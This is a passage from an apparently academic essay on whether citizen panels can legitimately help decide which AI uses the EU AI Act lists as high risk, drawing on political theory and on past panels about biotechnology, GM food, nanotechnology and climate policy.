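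Lafont's concession to Robert Goodin, another political theorist, supports the same conclusion. Goodin imagined a citizen who follows majorities because of a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen would not be deferring blindly.

The reply has two limits. First, outsiders can learn very little from a vote of 52 to 48 in a panel of 100, because with ordinary sampling error the informed public's support could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. Second, a landlord with two flats or a renter with old debts can often guess that they would have been in the minority, and a group that regularly loses has little reason to be reassured by an average. Both limits apply even if the panel is truly random, and a panel of volunteers is weaker evidence of what the informed public would think.

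Lafont also makes an argument that does not depend on numbers: people need to know the reason for a decision to accept it as their own, because different reasons commit them to different things. A panel might call tenant screening high risk because the software makes too many errors, because a home matters too much for automated scoring, or because applicants cannot refuse to be scored. If the reason is errors, a more accurate product might deserve to leave the high-risk tier. If the reason is the importance of a home, a more accurate product should stay in the tier, and software that decides on mortgages needs the same scrutiny. If the panel reported only its vote, the Commission would have to guess the panel's reason.

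As a partial answer, Ballangé (2024) proposes in a working paper that people should trust a panel's recommendations only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and its members can reasonably justify the result to people who did not take part. These conditions would let outsiders check the reasoning behind a panel's vote. They are also hard to meet, because people who changed their minds over several weekends cannot always explain why.

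### Members nobody can vote out

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and Nadia Urbinati criticise the wider movement to replace or supplement elections with lotteries. According to *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review by Pénigaud de Mourgues, one of the book's main charges is that an equal chance of selection is not political equality, because almost nobody is selected and the few who are can impose their decisions on everyone else. In an election, by contrast, all voters help to choose between competing programmes. Lafont and Urbinati also think that supporters of lotteries contradict themselves when they claim that a panel both mirrors the public and filters out poor judgements. A panel that has spent weeks learning about AI may well judge better than the public, but by then it no longer thinks as the public does.

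Pénigaud de Mourgues finds the charge of contradiction unconvincing, since elected parliaments also claim both to reflect society's views and to select the best of them. The reviewer also objects to the book's comparison of lottery supporters with populists and technocrats, because those supporters reject both the idea that one leader embodies the people and rule by experts.

The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. Voters can punish a member of parliament who neglects renters, but a panel disbands after its last meeting. Warren and Gastil see this as an advantage, because people who never face re-election have less reason to serve a particular group of supporters. Landemore's latest book, *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), offers other forms of accountability, such as a duty to give public reasons or a referendum on the panel's proposals. Courts and independent agencies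 also make important decisions without facing voters, but they have permanent members, published procedures and a higher body that can overturn them. A panel on tenant screening would need similar safeguards, as well as someone to correct a mistake discovered two years later.

Pénigaud de Mourgues's observations of two French citizens' conventions, on climate and on the end of life, raise another doubt about whether panel members naturally act as delegates for everyone else. Most members of the climate convention who answered a questionnaire said that they represented themselves or people like themselves, not the wider public. Members developed strong bonds, avoided procedures that would divide them, and disliked majority voting. They were also largely unaware of how much the organisers influenced their work. These are one scholar's observations of two large national panels, and Pénigaud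 de Mourgues warns against using them to predict how a panel with real power would behave.

### From standing in to deciding

Even if the first three claims hold, it does not follow that the panel is entitled to decide, because a panel can represent the public well enough to inform a decision but not well enough to make one. If it only advises, its advice, including any errors, is one input among others, and an elected or appointed body remains responsible for the outcome. If it decides, any doubt about its makeup or organisers also becomes a doubt about the law.

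Lafont accepts several uses of panels on these terms. Campaigners can cite a panel's findings when they contest an official decision, voters can consult them before a ballot, and the public can learn from them about new issues on which few people have settled views. For example, if the Commission decided only to monitor tenant screening, a renters' group could challenge that decision using a panel's reasons for listing it as high risk. The panel would then help people who are already trying to persuade others, rather than settle the question for them.

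Even a panel that only advises can make public support for a measure look larger than it is. Lafont describes a panel recommendation that wins 80% in a referendum instead of 65%, only because people with no opinion followed the panel. Opponents would then face public support that did not exist. Officials could misuse a panel on AI in a similar way, by presenting the votes of 60 people as the will of the public.

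Lafont accepts some decision-making power for panels but objects to powers that connect a panel directly to the political system and bypass everyone else. The legal scholar Ronald van Crombrugge has proposed citizen-initiated assemblies, in which a panel examines citizens' proposals and sends the ones it supports to parliament. Lafont approves, even though the panel can block a proposal. In their book, Lafont and Urbinati go further and endorse a system in which citizens start and ratify ballot measures while a panel selects and amends them. The EU holds no referendums on its own laws, so the Parliament and the Council would have to ratify an AI panel's proposals. In *Empowered Mini-Publics*, Lee (2024) considers the case for panels with binding powers and counts Lafont's objection among the more persuasive criticisms of them.

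The case for letting a panel check the list and object to parts of it therefore needs little more than the claims that the list involves value judgements and that the public should hear them discussed. If the panel advises on criteria, it must also be reasonably representative and give its reasons. If its decision is binding, people outside the panel need good grounds to accept the result even when they disagree with the panel's reasons, and the arguments above do not supply such grounds when the panel is divided.

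### Three bodies and one disputed use

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from the decision solving the problem well. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, including its openness, fairness and accountability. For tenant screening, no single body is best on all three.

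| | Elected parliament | Expert agency | Citizen panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: who has a say? | All voters, though few vote on this issue | The public only indirectly, through ministers and consultations | A few people, each with a similar chance of selection |
| Throughput: how good is the process? | Public debates and recorded votes, under party and lobbying pressure | Written reasons and court review, often in technical language | Hearings and discussion, if the organisers are fair |
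| Output: how good is the result? | Clear and binding, but slow to change | Strong on error rates and bias, and able to revise | Strong on trade-offs, weak on technical detail and follow-up |

An elected parliament has the best claim to decide whether landlords should have new legal duties. But tenant screening is unlikely to decide an election, and parliamentarians may give it little time. An expert agency could test whether screening software rejects people with foreign names more often, and test again after an update. The agency's claim is weaker when it must decide how much unfairness is too much, because measurements can't settle that. If it makes this decision quietly in a guidance document, the public may never learn that anyone made a choice.

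A panel would be most useful at that same moment. Its members could hear from an applicant whom the software had wrongly rejected and from a small landlord who had lost a year's rent, then say which mistake they consider worse and why. They would be poorly placed to audit the software or track the market over the following years. Poor organisation would also hurt a panel more than a parliament, because a panel is unelected and relies almost entirely on the quality of its process.

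Ballangé (2025), in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis*, questions whether panels can repair trust in government, because people's trust in a panel depends on their confidence in the system that authorises it and responds to it. If tenants already expect the Commission to side with industry, they may also distrust a panel it convenes. This is a reason against using a panel mainly to make an unpopular classification easier to accept.

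### Which claims evidence can test

The claim that people deserve a say in the rules they live under is a moral one, so surveys can't prove or refute it. Lafont makes a related point about research on public attitudes. One study found that people were more likely to accept an assembly's decision when they saw its members as similar to themselves, even after accounting for whether they liked the outcome. But people can accept an unfair process or reject a fair one.

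Researchers could partly test the claim that classification involves value judgements by giving experts the same file on tenant screening and seeing whether they agree on the facts but still disagree about the risk tier. If most disagreements disappeared once everyone had the same data, the case for a panel would be much weaker.

Evidence matters most for the claim that a panel can stand in for the public. Researchers can compare a panel's members with the population, including people who never answer invitations, and examine how much organisers and experts shape the result. They can also run several panels on the same question. If three separately recruited panels heard the same evidence on tenant screening and all voted to list it as high risk for similar reasons, the Commission would have good grounds to treat their view as the view of an informed public. If the panels disagreed, any one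 panel's result would depend a good deal on chance.

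## Citizen panels on biotechnology and nanotechnology

Gene technology posed a problem for lawmakers similar to the one AI poses now. The same methods could produce medicines, alter crops and farm animals, or screen job applicants for inherited disease, and a person could support one use and object to another. Since 1987, public bodies in several countries have asked citizen panels what to allow, mostly through consensus conferences of about fifteen people. Later panels considered nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some of these panels had to decide which uses of a general technology were acceptable and on what conditions, though none assigned uses to legal risk tiers.

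### The Danish clause on animals, 1987

Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, quote a well-known account that the Danish conferences of the late 1980s influenced parliament to exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme. They add that nobody can prove a conference was decisive, since the government might have chosen the same policy anyway. Readers can trace the claim more closely in the parliamentary record.

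Bertel Haarder, the education minister, proposed the programme in November 1986, with a budget of 500 million kroner up to 1990. The Danish parliament first debated it on 4 December (Folketinget, 1986). Speakers discussed cleaner factories, new industrial crops and how closely universities should work with companies, but nobody proposed excluding animals from the programme. Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party wanted money for critical research and mentioned the public's uncertainty about the new technology.

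The exclusion appears five months later in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), a report that parliament's research committee delivered on 7 May 1987. The committee stated that the programme could not support genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals, and that it could fund work on higher animals only at the level of cells. Parliament passed the amended programme on 21 May by 103 votes to 6.

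The clause was narrower than the usual account suggests. It limited what one public fund could pay for, but the fund could still support research on animal cells. The clause did not restrict companies that paid for their own work.

Two members praised the clause in the final debate, and neither credited the panel. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said the thought of fantasy animals had terrified audiences at countless meetings around the country, and she attributed the change partly to the time parliament had taken to discuss the matter. Rahbæk Møller was glad to dismiss any fear that the programme would produce such animals. The only speaker to cite the consensus conference in the transcript, Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), was Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists, whose party voted against the whole programme. She told parliament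 that the participants had disagreed about gene technology but shared the same doubts, because researchers and industry had left so many of their questions unanswered. She wanted a proper public debate before parliament funded any of this research.

The committee settled its wording by 7 May. On 21 May, Bruun Olesen spoke of a conference that the Danish Board of Technology had just held. If the panel reported after 7 May, it cannot have prompted the clause.

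There were other likely causes. NOAH, an environmental group, had written to the committee in March to criticise cloning and a hormone that raised cows' milk yield, and had asked about the ethics. Parliament was already cautious before any panel met. A 1986 law, described in The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment unless the minister approved a special case. The panel may have reinforced a worry that politicians had already heard at public meetings, but the record does not support a stronger claim.

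The decision clearly strengthened the panel's organiser. Parliament put the Board in charge of the programme's money for public information and technology assessment, which came to 3 million kroner for 1987 and 6 million for 1988.

### Animals for farms and animals for medicine

In November 1992 the Board held a consensus conference on what it called technological animals. According to another account that Goodin and Dryzek quote, the panel condemned designing animals to suit the harsh conditions of existing farming, but endorsed genetic engineering that would help treat incurable diseases. The panel judged the technique by its purpose, much as the AI Act places the same kind of software in different tiers depending on its use.

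The panel also gave a reason for its verdict that other people could apply to cases the panel never discussed. By this reasoning, a pig altered to tolerate crowding would be unacceptable, and a sheep altered to produce a medicine in its milk would probably be acceptable. An official who knew only that the panel had voted against "modified farm animals" would have had no basis for treating the two cases differently.

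Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, calls lay people in such a panel open-minded, responsible and pragmatic, and says they do as good a job as an ethicist, with much more political credibility. Klüver also wrote the Board's report on its own biotechnology work, so this is an insider's opinion. But it fits the panel's decision, since a panel that merely feared the technology would have rejected the medical uses too.

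Novo Nordisk, a large Danish biotechnology firm, made the clearest use of the distinction. After the conference, it reconsidered its research strategy and wanted to concentrate on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses. Representatives of the Danish Council of Industry agreed that firms had gained from the conferences, because developers could foresee objections early and improve their products. Novo Nordisk's plans were only intentions, which a company can drop when the market changes. Still, an AI provider that knew which uses a panel had found unacceptable, and why, could avoid building them before any law applied.

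The Board also asked panels directly what to permit. Its conference of 22 to 25 September 1995 dealt with gene therapy, the treatment of disease by changing a patient's genes. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, lay members were to judge, among other things, whether Denmark should allow gene therapy. The Board published the panel's document with papers by experts to inform decisions that parliament had yet to make.

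Goodin and Dryzek describe a Danish custom, without legal force, that parliament and the parties respond explicitly to a conference's recommendations. The Board also organised local debates after each conference. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament about the conferences' influence, and concluded that citizens' participation should be seen as a facilitating mechanism rather than a substitute.

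### Britain's first panel, 1994

Britain copied the Danish format in 1994 for a conference on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum in London organised it with the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), which funds research in the field. They advertised for volunteers and drew 16 at random from the 400 people who replied, according to The Independent. The members included a retired engineer, a pilot and a road sweeper, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*, which presents the event as an alternative to the "deficit model", the idea that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it and that information will remove that distrust.

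The panel spent two weekends preparing and arrived at seven questions. The questions it considered included why anyone needed the technology. Risk assessors do not usually ask this, because their job starts with a product that somebody already wants to sell. The AI Act counts benefits among its eleven criteria, so the panel's question would be legally relevant for AI.

Members then questioned experts for three days in front of the public and the press. Times Higher Education names a scientist from BBSRC, a member of the government committee on releasing genetically altered organisms, a manager from Zeneca Seeds and a campaigner from Greenpeace. They represented a fair spread of opinion, although one of the organisers had supplied a witness. The panel wrote its eight-page report without outside help.

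Tom Blundell, BBSRC's chief executive, congratulated the members and said the council would consider their findings in its funding discussions. Anne Campbell, an MP, thought parliament might learn something from the non-adversarial method. Neither remark committed anyone to answer the report point by point. Blundell's promise came from a body that awards grants, but the panel's subject was how Britain should regulate the technology. A panel on AI would face the same mismatch if a research ministry sponsored it while the Commission controlled the list of high-risk uses.

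### Cautious panels and confident governments

By the end of the 1990s, several countries had held consensus conferences on genetically modified (GM) food. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker (2008) compared those in Denmark, France and the United States, and showed that what such a panel can achieve depends heavily on the country's political system.

Different kinds of organisers ran the citizen panels in Denmark, France and the United States. The Danish Board of Technology put the question to 14 citizens in March 1999. In France, where politicians and engineers had usually decided such matters without consulting the public, a parliamentary office for assessing science and technology ran the 1998 conference on genetic modification in agriculture and food. IIED's *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* stresses that a conference's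 value depends on how the organisers frame the issue. In the United States, university researchers have run Citizens' Technology Forums, an American version of the Danish model, with biotechnology among the early topics. A parliament can hardly overlook a report it paid for, but academic organisers have to bring theirs to the attention of people in power.

In *Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics* (2009), Dryzek and colleagues widened the comparison to France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. Where possible, they compared panels that had used the same consensus conference design, to limit the effect of differences in method. The lay panels leaned towards precaution, while governing elites more often had a "Promethean" outlook, meaning confidence that human ingenuity will overcome any problems a technology causes. Dryzek and colleagues found good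 structural reasons for the gap. One might be that ministers, unlike panel members, have to answer for jobs and investment.

If the gap is this regular, it is puzzling that governments sponsor panels at all. A government that convenes a panel on GM food and then ignores it cannot expect the panel to make its policy more legitimate. According to the study, panels can make policy more legitimate only where elites soften their outlook. Its example is Denmark, where the idea that environmental protection and economic growth can support each other had taken hold in politics. The parliamentary debates of 1986 and 1987 fit this explanation, since members from left and right wanted the biotechnology programme and most also wanted limits on it.

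The finding about precaution compares panels with governing elites, not with the rest of the public, so it cannot show whether discussion made the members cautious or whether they already were. The panels in all six countries dealt with food, which people eat daily and can usually replace with something else. An AI system that helps doctors read scans may meet much less resistance.

Cautious panels did not always call for a ban either. Goodin and Dryzek describe a 1999 consensus conference in Australia, held when the country had hardly begun to debate GM food. Monsanto, the main company selling the technology, sent a representative who treated the panel members as people who needed to be taught and reassured. They reacted with such hostility that the representative gave up a reserved seat on the floor and sat in the balcony when the report was delivered. Even so, the panel recommended proceeding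 with care, without a ban or moratorium. Members of the legislature later cited the conference in debate, and both Monsanto and the government's main research organisation concluded that they had to talk with the public instead of only informing it.

A high-risk tier suits this kind of caution because it lets a use go ahead on conditions. If panels on AI behaved like those on GM food, they would probably list more uses as high risk than the Commission has. Industry would complain that the panels were biased, although the Commission's demand for demonstrable risk favours listing fewer uses.

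### The end of the Danish Board of Technology

Even in Denmark, where panels had the firmest place in politics, the arrangement did not last. The Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011 before the government dissolved it, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases in public participation. The law abolishing the Board passed in November 2011. It also ended the annual state subsidy, the duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technology, and the yearly report to the parliamentary committee on science and technology.

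A private non-profit successor, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, started in June 2012 and still runs consensus conferences. It takes on projects from public authorities, associations, companies and others. The old Board could start a conference on its own initiative, but the Foundation has to find somebody willing to pay, so a technology that no authority or company wants to discuss may never reach a panel.

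An EU panel on Annex III would face the same risk if it depended on a yearly budget decision. A panel would need a basis in the AI Act itself to secure its place in the yearly review, and the Danish case shows that a legislature can repeal even a statutory basis.

### "GM Nation?", 2003

In June 2003 the British government sponsored "GM Nation?", a national debate on genetically modified food. Organisers at arm's length from the government held about 675 community meetings that anyone could attend. At the same time, they ran ten smaller groups, called "Narrow but Deep", which were the only part of the debate that resembled a citizen panel. Each group met for two full days, a fortnight apart, to discuss the issues raised at the open meetings. The groups were meant to give a more structured view and to check the results of the meetings.

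The official report drew five messages from the debate:

- People were generally uneasy about GM.
- The more they engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes and the more intense their concerns.
- There was little support for early commercial growing.
- Mistrust of government and multinational companies was widespread.
- People wanted to know more and wanted further research.

The second message has two possible explanations. Learning about GM may have made people more wary of it, or those who were already worried may have engaged the most. The second explanation is hard to rule out for the open meetings, because people who care strongly about a subject are the most likely to attend. Stakeholder consultation has the same weakness, so the smaller groups are better evidence. Goodin and Dryzek report that clear messages emerged from both the open meetings and the smaller groups, so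 activists at the open meetings were probably not the only source of the caution.

In its reply, the government promised to take public concern seriously and concluded that it would keep assessing GM crops case by case, under rules it mostly thought adequate. It also announced some further action on consumer labelling, on choice for consumers and farmers, and on keeping GM and non-GM crops apart. Goodin and Dryzek think the debate achieved more than this modest list suggests. Parts of the government had hoped the debate would endorse GM food and wanted policy to move in that direction, but policy did not do so after the debate.

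The exercise was not widely respected. Many people expected it to have no effect on policy, and the government's statements and actions during it further reduced its credibility.

Participants in the debate gave a view of GM as a whole, and the government replied with a procedure for judging one crop at a time. Knowing that participants were "generally uneasy" would not have helped an assessor decide on an application for a particular maize. If the groups had considered specific crops, such as one that resists insects, one that tolerates more weedkiller and one with added vitamins, the government would have found it harder to reply that case-by-case assessment already dealt with their concerns.

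Britain's labelling and separation measures fit a wider pattern. Levidow (2022) studied participatory assessments of farm biotechnology and found that they had, to some extent, helped to hold governments accountable for regulatory criteria, but not for innovation choices. Organisers tended to treat the common problem as how to make the technology safe or acceptable, while some participants disputed that this was the problem. Citizens could influence the conditions under which companies sold GM crops more easily than the decision to develop such crops. This is fairly encouraging for the AI Act, since the high-risk tier is a set of conditions. But a panel whose members thought that nobody should be developing a certain kind of AI would find the question too narrow.

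### Nanotechnology and human enhancement

When nanotechnology became a political subject in the 2000s, legislators tried to involve the public earlier than they had with GM food. A 2003 US law named consensus conferences as one way for the responsible agency to ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns received attention while the technology was still developing. The regional council of Île-de-France, the region around Paris, held a citizens' conference on nanotechnology in 2006. The United States held the National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008, and Laurent observed its preparation (*Replicating participatory devices*, 2009).

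The forum was part of a research programme at Arizona State University funded by the US National Science Foundation. A team at North Carolina State University, led by the political scientist Patrick Hamlett, coordinated it. Six universities, from New Hampshire to California, each recruited a panel of about 15 people. Each panel met locally to discuss the same background material and questioned experts online.

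The organisers decided that nanotechnology was too broad for a useful discussion, so they chose human enhancement, meaning technologies designed to improve people's physical or mental performance, including devices that act on the brain. Few such products existed, so the background material described three plausible future scenarios. Scientists had helped to write them, other experts had checked them, and the public could comment on them online.

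A panel on AI could use scenarios in the same way, because a list of high-risk uses has to cover systems that are only just coming onto the market. However, this method gives some influence to whoever writes the scenarios. Unless someone describes a future in which an employer demands that staff use a brain stimulator, members cannot consider it. While drafting the scenarios, the organisers argued about whether the text made technological progress sound inevitable.

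The forum put one question to six panels, which could have shown how much a verdict depends on chance, but the panels differed in more than their members. Sites recruited in different ways, and Arizona deliberately over-represented minorities. Newspaper advertisements brought in too few people, and one organiser handed out flyers around the city. The coordinator did not set a single method for leading discussions, so some sites hired professional facilitators and others developed their own approach. Any disagreement between panels could therefore have come from the members, the recruitment or the person running the meeting. Researchers who repeat the exercise for AI would do better to recruit and lead discussions the same way at every site.

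The forum differed most from the Danish conferences in its purpose. Hamlett had used earlier forums to study how powerful speakers dominate a group, and told partners in March 2007 that "we will get publications out of it". Laurent concludes from this and the French case that each organiser redefines the citizens' role, so a country cannot simply import the consensus conference as a fixed instrument. The Danish citizens advised a parliament that was about to decide, while those in the American forum were also the subjects of a study of group discussion. That is a respectable aim, but it gives no public authority a reason to act on what the citizens say.

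### Did anyone use the panels' distinctions?

The best-documented example of lay people sorting uses involves animals, but Danish panels also considered other uses of biotechnology. According to the account quoted by Goodin and Dryzek, the conferences of the late 1980s influenced a law parliament passed to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance. The law also dealt with uses, since a test that is welcome in a clinic becomes a threat when an employer orders it. Annex III takes a similar approach to AI in employment and insurance.

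The third case is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs. After a 1989 conference, the Danish parliament prohibited it for everything except dry spices, and Denmark kept that policy.

| Case | The line | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Danish research money, 1987 | Work on animal cells could get money, work on whole higher animals could not | Parliament, though the panel's part is uncertain |
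| Food irradiation in Denmark, 1989 | Dry spices allowed, all other foods prohibited | Parliament |
| Altered animals in Denmark, 1992 | Medical purposes accepted, adapting animals to existing farming rejected | A company, in its research plans |
| GM food in Britain, 2003 | No line between uses, only general caution | The government, which added conditions but kept its procedure |

Panels could therefore distinguish between uses of one technology when they had a bounded question. The Danish cases also suggest that an authority can adopt such a distinction more easily than a general feeling about the technology, because it can write the distinction into a budget or a law. Denmark had other advantages, including a cautious parliament and an organiser close to it, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the panels' advice.

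None of these exercises ranked a list as long as Annex III, or compared a new use with one already listed, as Article 7 requires. The Danish panel of 1992 accepted one purpose and rejected another, which is simpler than deciding whether breeding animals for harsher conditions is worse than releasing an altered plant. A panel of fifteen people could compare tenant screening with a few listed uses, such as credit scoring and the sorting of job applicants, in the four days of a consensus conference. Comparing every use in the Annex would take far more time, or several panels that each covered one area.

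## Climate assemblies and how far governments follow citizen panels

By the end of 2022, ten European countries and the EU had each put climate policy to a citizen panel, usually a much larger one than the Danish conferences on biotechnology. Politicians had often fixed the aim in advance, as they have in the AI Act, and the members worked on how strict the rules should be and who should bear the cost. These assemblies are useful for studying uptake, the degree to which public authorities act on a panel's recommendations because the panel made them. Uptake is hard to establish because a government may adopt a recommendation it would have adopted anyway, and most published counts of success include such cases.

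Three national assemblies show how differently a panel's report can travel.

| | Ireland | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 99 | 150 | 108 |
| Who called it | Parliament | The president | Committees of the House of Commons |
| Time spent on climate | Two weekends | Seven sessions | Six weekends |
| Question | How to make Ireland a leader on climate change | How to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030, fairly | How to reach net zero by 2050 |
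| Who took up the report | A special parliamentary committee | The government, then parliament | The same committees, which do not make policy |

### Ireland, 2016 to 2018

The Irish Citizens' Assembly is best known for its work on abortion, but climate change was also one of its five topics. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of European climate assemblies, points out that the Irish members had only two weekends for the topic. In that time they agreed on 13 recommendations, including a tax on greenhouse gases from farming and an independent body with legal powers to keep climate change at the centre of policy.

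Parliament set up a special committee in 2018 to consider the assembly's climate report, as it had done with the recommendations on abortion. In March 2019 the committee, which included members of all the main parties, endorsed most of the citizens' proposals, though not the farm tax. The government published a Climate Action Plan that June. In 2021 parliament passed a climate act that wrote the aim of a climate-neutral economy by 2050 into law, introduced five-year limits on emissions and gave the state's independent climate advisers a larger role.

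The assembly clearly led to the committee, because parliament created the committee to deal with the assembly's report. The assembly's influence on the later steps is less clear, because the Green Party had joined the government by 2021 and would have wanted a climate act anyway. Politicians dropped the farm tax, which would have angered a powerful industry, at the first stage where they had a say.

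### France and the promise of "no filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention on Climate on 25 April 2019, at the end of a national debate. Its 150 members had to find ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". According to the CESE, a constitutional advisory council that hosted the Convention, the members delivered their 149 proposals on 21 June 2020 and met the president on 29 June. Legal experts had helped them draft the proposals so that the text could go straight to parliament. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, writing before the Convention's report came out, thought this would leave public authorities less room to "translate" it.

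The president had promised to pass the proposals on *sans filtre* (without filter), and sources give at least three accounts of what that meant. *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), by the French think tank Terra Nova, states that the most fully worked-out proposals were to go unfiltered to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulations. Natura Sciences, an environmental news site, reports that Macron rejected three proposals (a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution) and undertook to pass on the other 146. A written government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, went further, stating that the president had committed himself to carrying out all but those three.

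These promises differ because parliament can reject a proposal it receives, whereas a promise to carry the proposal out leaves parliament no choice. A minister could therefore say the government had kept its word while a Convention member said the government had broken it, and each could cite a text.

The climate bill reached parliament early in 2021. The committee examining it began by hearing nine members of the Convention. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the committee's chair told them that the bill came from their proposals. A member of the government later told MPs that the Convention had given rise to the law, which passed in August 2021.

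The members were more critical. When they met again from 26 to 28 February 2021, they gave the government's response an average of barely 2.5 out of 10, and none of the six themes reached the pass mark. The treatment of ecocide, meaning grave damage to the environment, scored 2.7, because the Convention had asked for it to be made a crime and the government proposed a lesser offence. A source at the ministry for ecological transition told the press that the marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about disagreeing on ecocide. The law passed six months later, so the members were judging the bill and the measures already under way.

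Counts of what the government had adopted differ just as much. In December 2020 the government listed 51 measures as partly or fully carried out, but Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, objected that about thirty of them fell far short, according to CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). The network also found that twelve measures on the government's list should have been in the 2021 budget bill but were not. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* gives the government's reasoning for each. For example, the Convention wanted support for compostable packaging made from plant materials, to ease the end of single-use plastic. The government replied that its recovery plan would develop recycling and give local councils 80 million euros to handle food and garden waste. That grant would do little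 for a firm that makes compostable packaging.

Other changes are harder to classify. The Convention proposed a carbon score on all consumer products and services, and the bill turned this into a broader environmental label. A strict count would record this as a modified proposal, but two of the Convention's expert advisers saw it as an improvement, because a label that counts only carbon could hide other damage, such as the use of scarce resources (Martin and Geoffron, 2021, *Tableau du Groupe d'appui*).

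Lage and colleagues cite France as a country where most of the recommendations were already in force or being planned. That is hard to reconcile with an average mark of 2.5, unless "planned" is defined very broadly. In March 2023 France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes, opened an inquiry into how well the government was carrying out the measures in the 2021 law, but this cannot show what happened to proposals left out of the law.

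### Climate Assembly UK, 2020

Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK after parliament had made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. The 108 members therefore discussed how to reach the target and had no mandate to reconsider it.

The members voted on some measures and ranked others by preference. Lage and colleagues could not calculate an approval rate for the ranked options because the report does not state whether members agreed with each one. A panel on AI could have the same problem. If its members ranked ten uses from most to least risky, the Commission would know the order but not where to draw the line between high risk and limited risk, unless the members also voted on that.

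Select committees can question ministers and publish criticism, but they cannot commit the government to a policy. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory expert adviser, drew on the assembly's findings in its December 2020 advice on future emissions limits, but the government's Net Zero Strategy of October 2021 left out the frequent flyer tax that the assembly had supported.

Researchers have since made that process more systematic. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) fed the views of citizen panels into models of the energy system. The panels supported a wide range of measures to reduce energy use, and the reduction in the resulting scenario was comparable to the 45% cut that earlier work had found technically feasible between 2025 and 2050. The study describes such scenarios as having "a clear social mandate", which is too strong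 because panel members attached conditions, above all steady leadership and accountability from the government. A model has no obvious way to represent a government whose commitment fades partway through.

### What the assemblies wanted and what governments had planned

Lage and colleagues compared the recommendations of eleven climate assemblies, held in ten European countries and at EU level, with the energy and climate plans that EU member states must submit to the Commission. They looked for "sufficiency" policies, such as a ban on advertising products that harm the climate. These policies reduce total consumption and production by changing habits, rather than making the same consumption cleaner. Six researchers read all the reports in the original languages, sorted each recommendation, and had a colleague check every entry.

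The assemblies made 860 recommendations on cutting emissions, and 332 of them (39%) involved sufficiency. In the eight countries that had both an assembly and a government plan, sufficiency accounted for 40% of the assemblies' recommendations (240 of 596) and 8% of the governments' policies (66 of 812). Assemblies relied on regulation for 34% of their sufficiency policies, compared with 11% for governments, which made more use of subsidies, taxes and market measures. Assembly members approved the sufficiency recommendations by 93% on average, and regulations were among the most popular.

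The comparison shows how far the assemblies' recommendations and the governments' plans differed, but it cannot show whether governments ignored the assemblies or changed course after hearing from them. Governments had to submit their plans by the end of 2019, and of the eight national assemblies only the Irish one had reported by then.

The 93% is an average over proposals that had already passed. The researchers deleted entries that fewer than half the members had approved, since those were not recommendations, and they counted assemblies that worked by consensus at or near 100%. The figure shows that members rarely split narrowly over what they recommended, which helps a panel's claim to speak for an informed public, but it reveals little about how divided they were beforehand.

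Lage and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. The template for the national plans has chapters on renewables, efficiency and markets but none on sufficiency, so officials had no obvious place to put such policies. Ministers worry about jobs, growth and re-election, and they hear more from industry. Panel members don't face re-election, but they also have less time and expertise to work out side effects, so they may recommend policies with drawbacks they haven't noticed. The researchers conclude that a lack of legitimacy is probably not the main obstacle to these policies.

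That conclusion treats a panel's approval as a sign of what the public would accept. In a French survey reported in the same study, however, most respondents supported most of the Convention's measures, yet they distrusted the Convention and did not see it as representative. Similarly, public agreement with an AI panel's list of high-risk uses would not prove that the public accepted the panel as the body to draw up the list.

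### Counting what authorities adopt

The OECD's international count is the largest, although it covers only 55 of the 289 cases. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 of those 55 cases, including 20 in which they had carried out all of them. They had carried out none in six cases.

Authorities may have carried out more than half of the recommendations in anywhere from 15% to 96% of the whole collection, because the outcome of 234 cases is unknown. The share would be 15% if they did so in none of the unknown cases and 96% if they did so in all of them. Narrowing this range would require assumptions about why the information is missing.

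The way the OECD chose its cases also raises the count. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė included a panel only if it met three criteria: representativeness, deliberation and impact. Public authorities with the power to act had commissioned every case. Germany's 2021 climate assembly would not have qualified, because a campaigning association called it. According to the OECD, 52% of the cases were local, 15% were national and 3%, or eight cases, were international. The typical case is a council deciding about roads or a hospital, where the authority can see the result within a few years. With so few international cases, the collection offers little guidance on what the Commission would do with a panel's advice.

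The authors were cautious and wanted more research on whether authorities tend to accept only recommendations that cost little or already fit their agenda.

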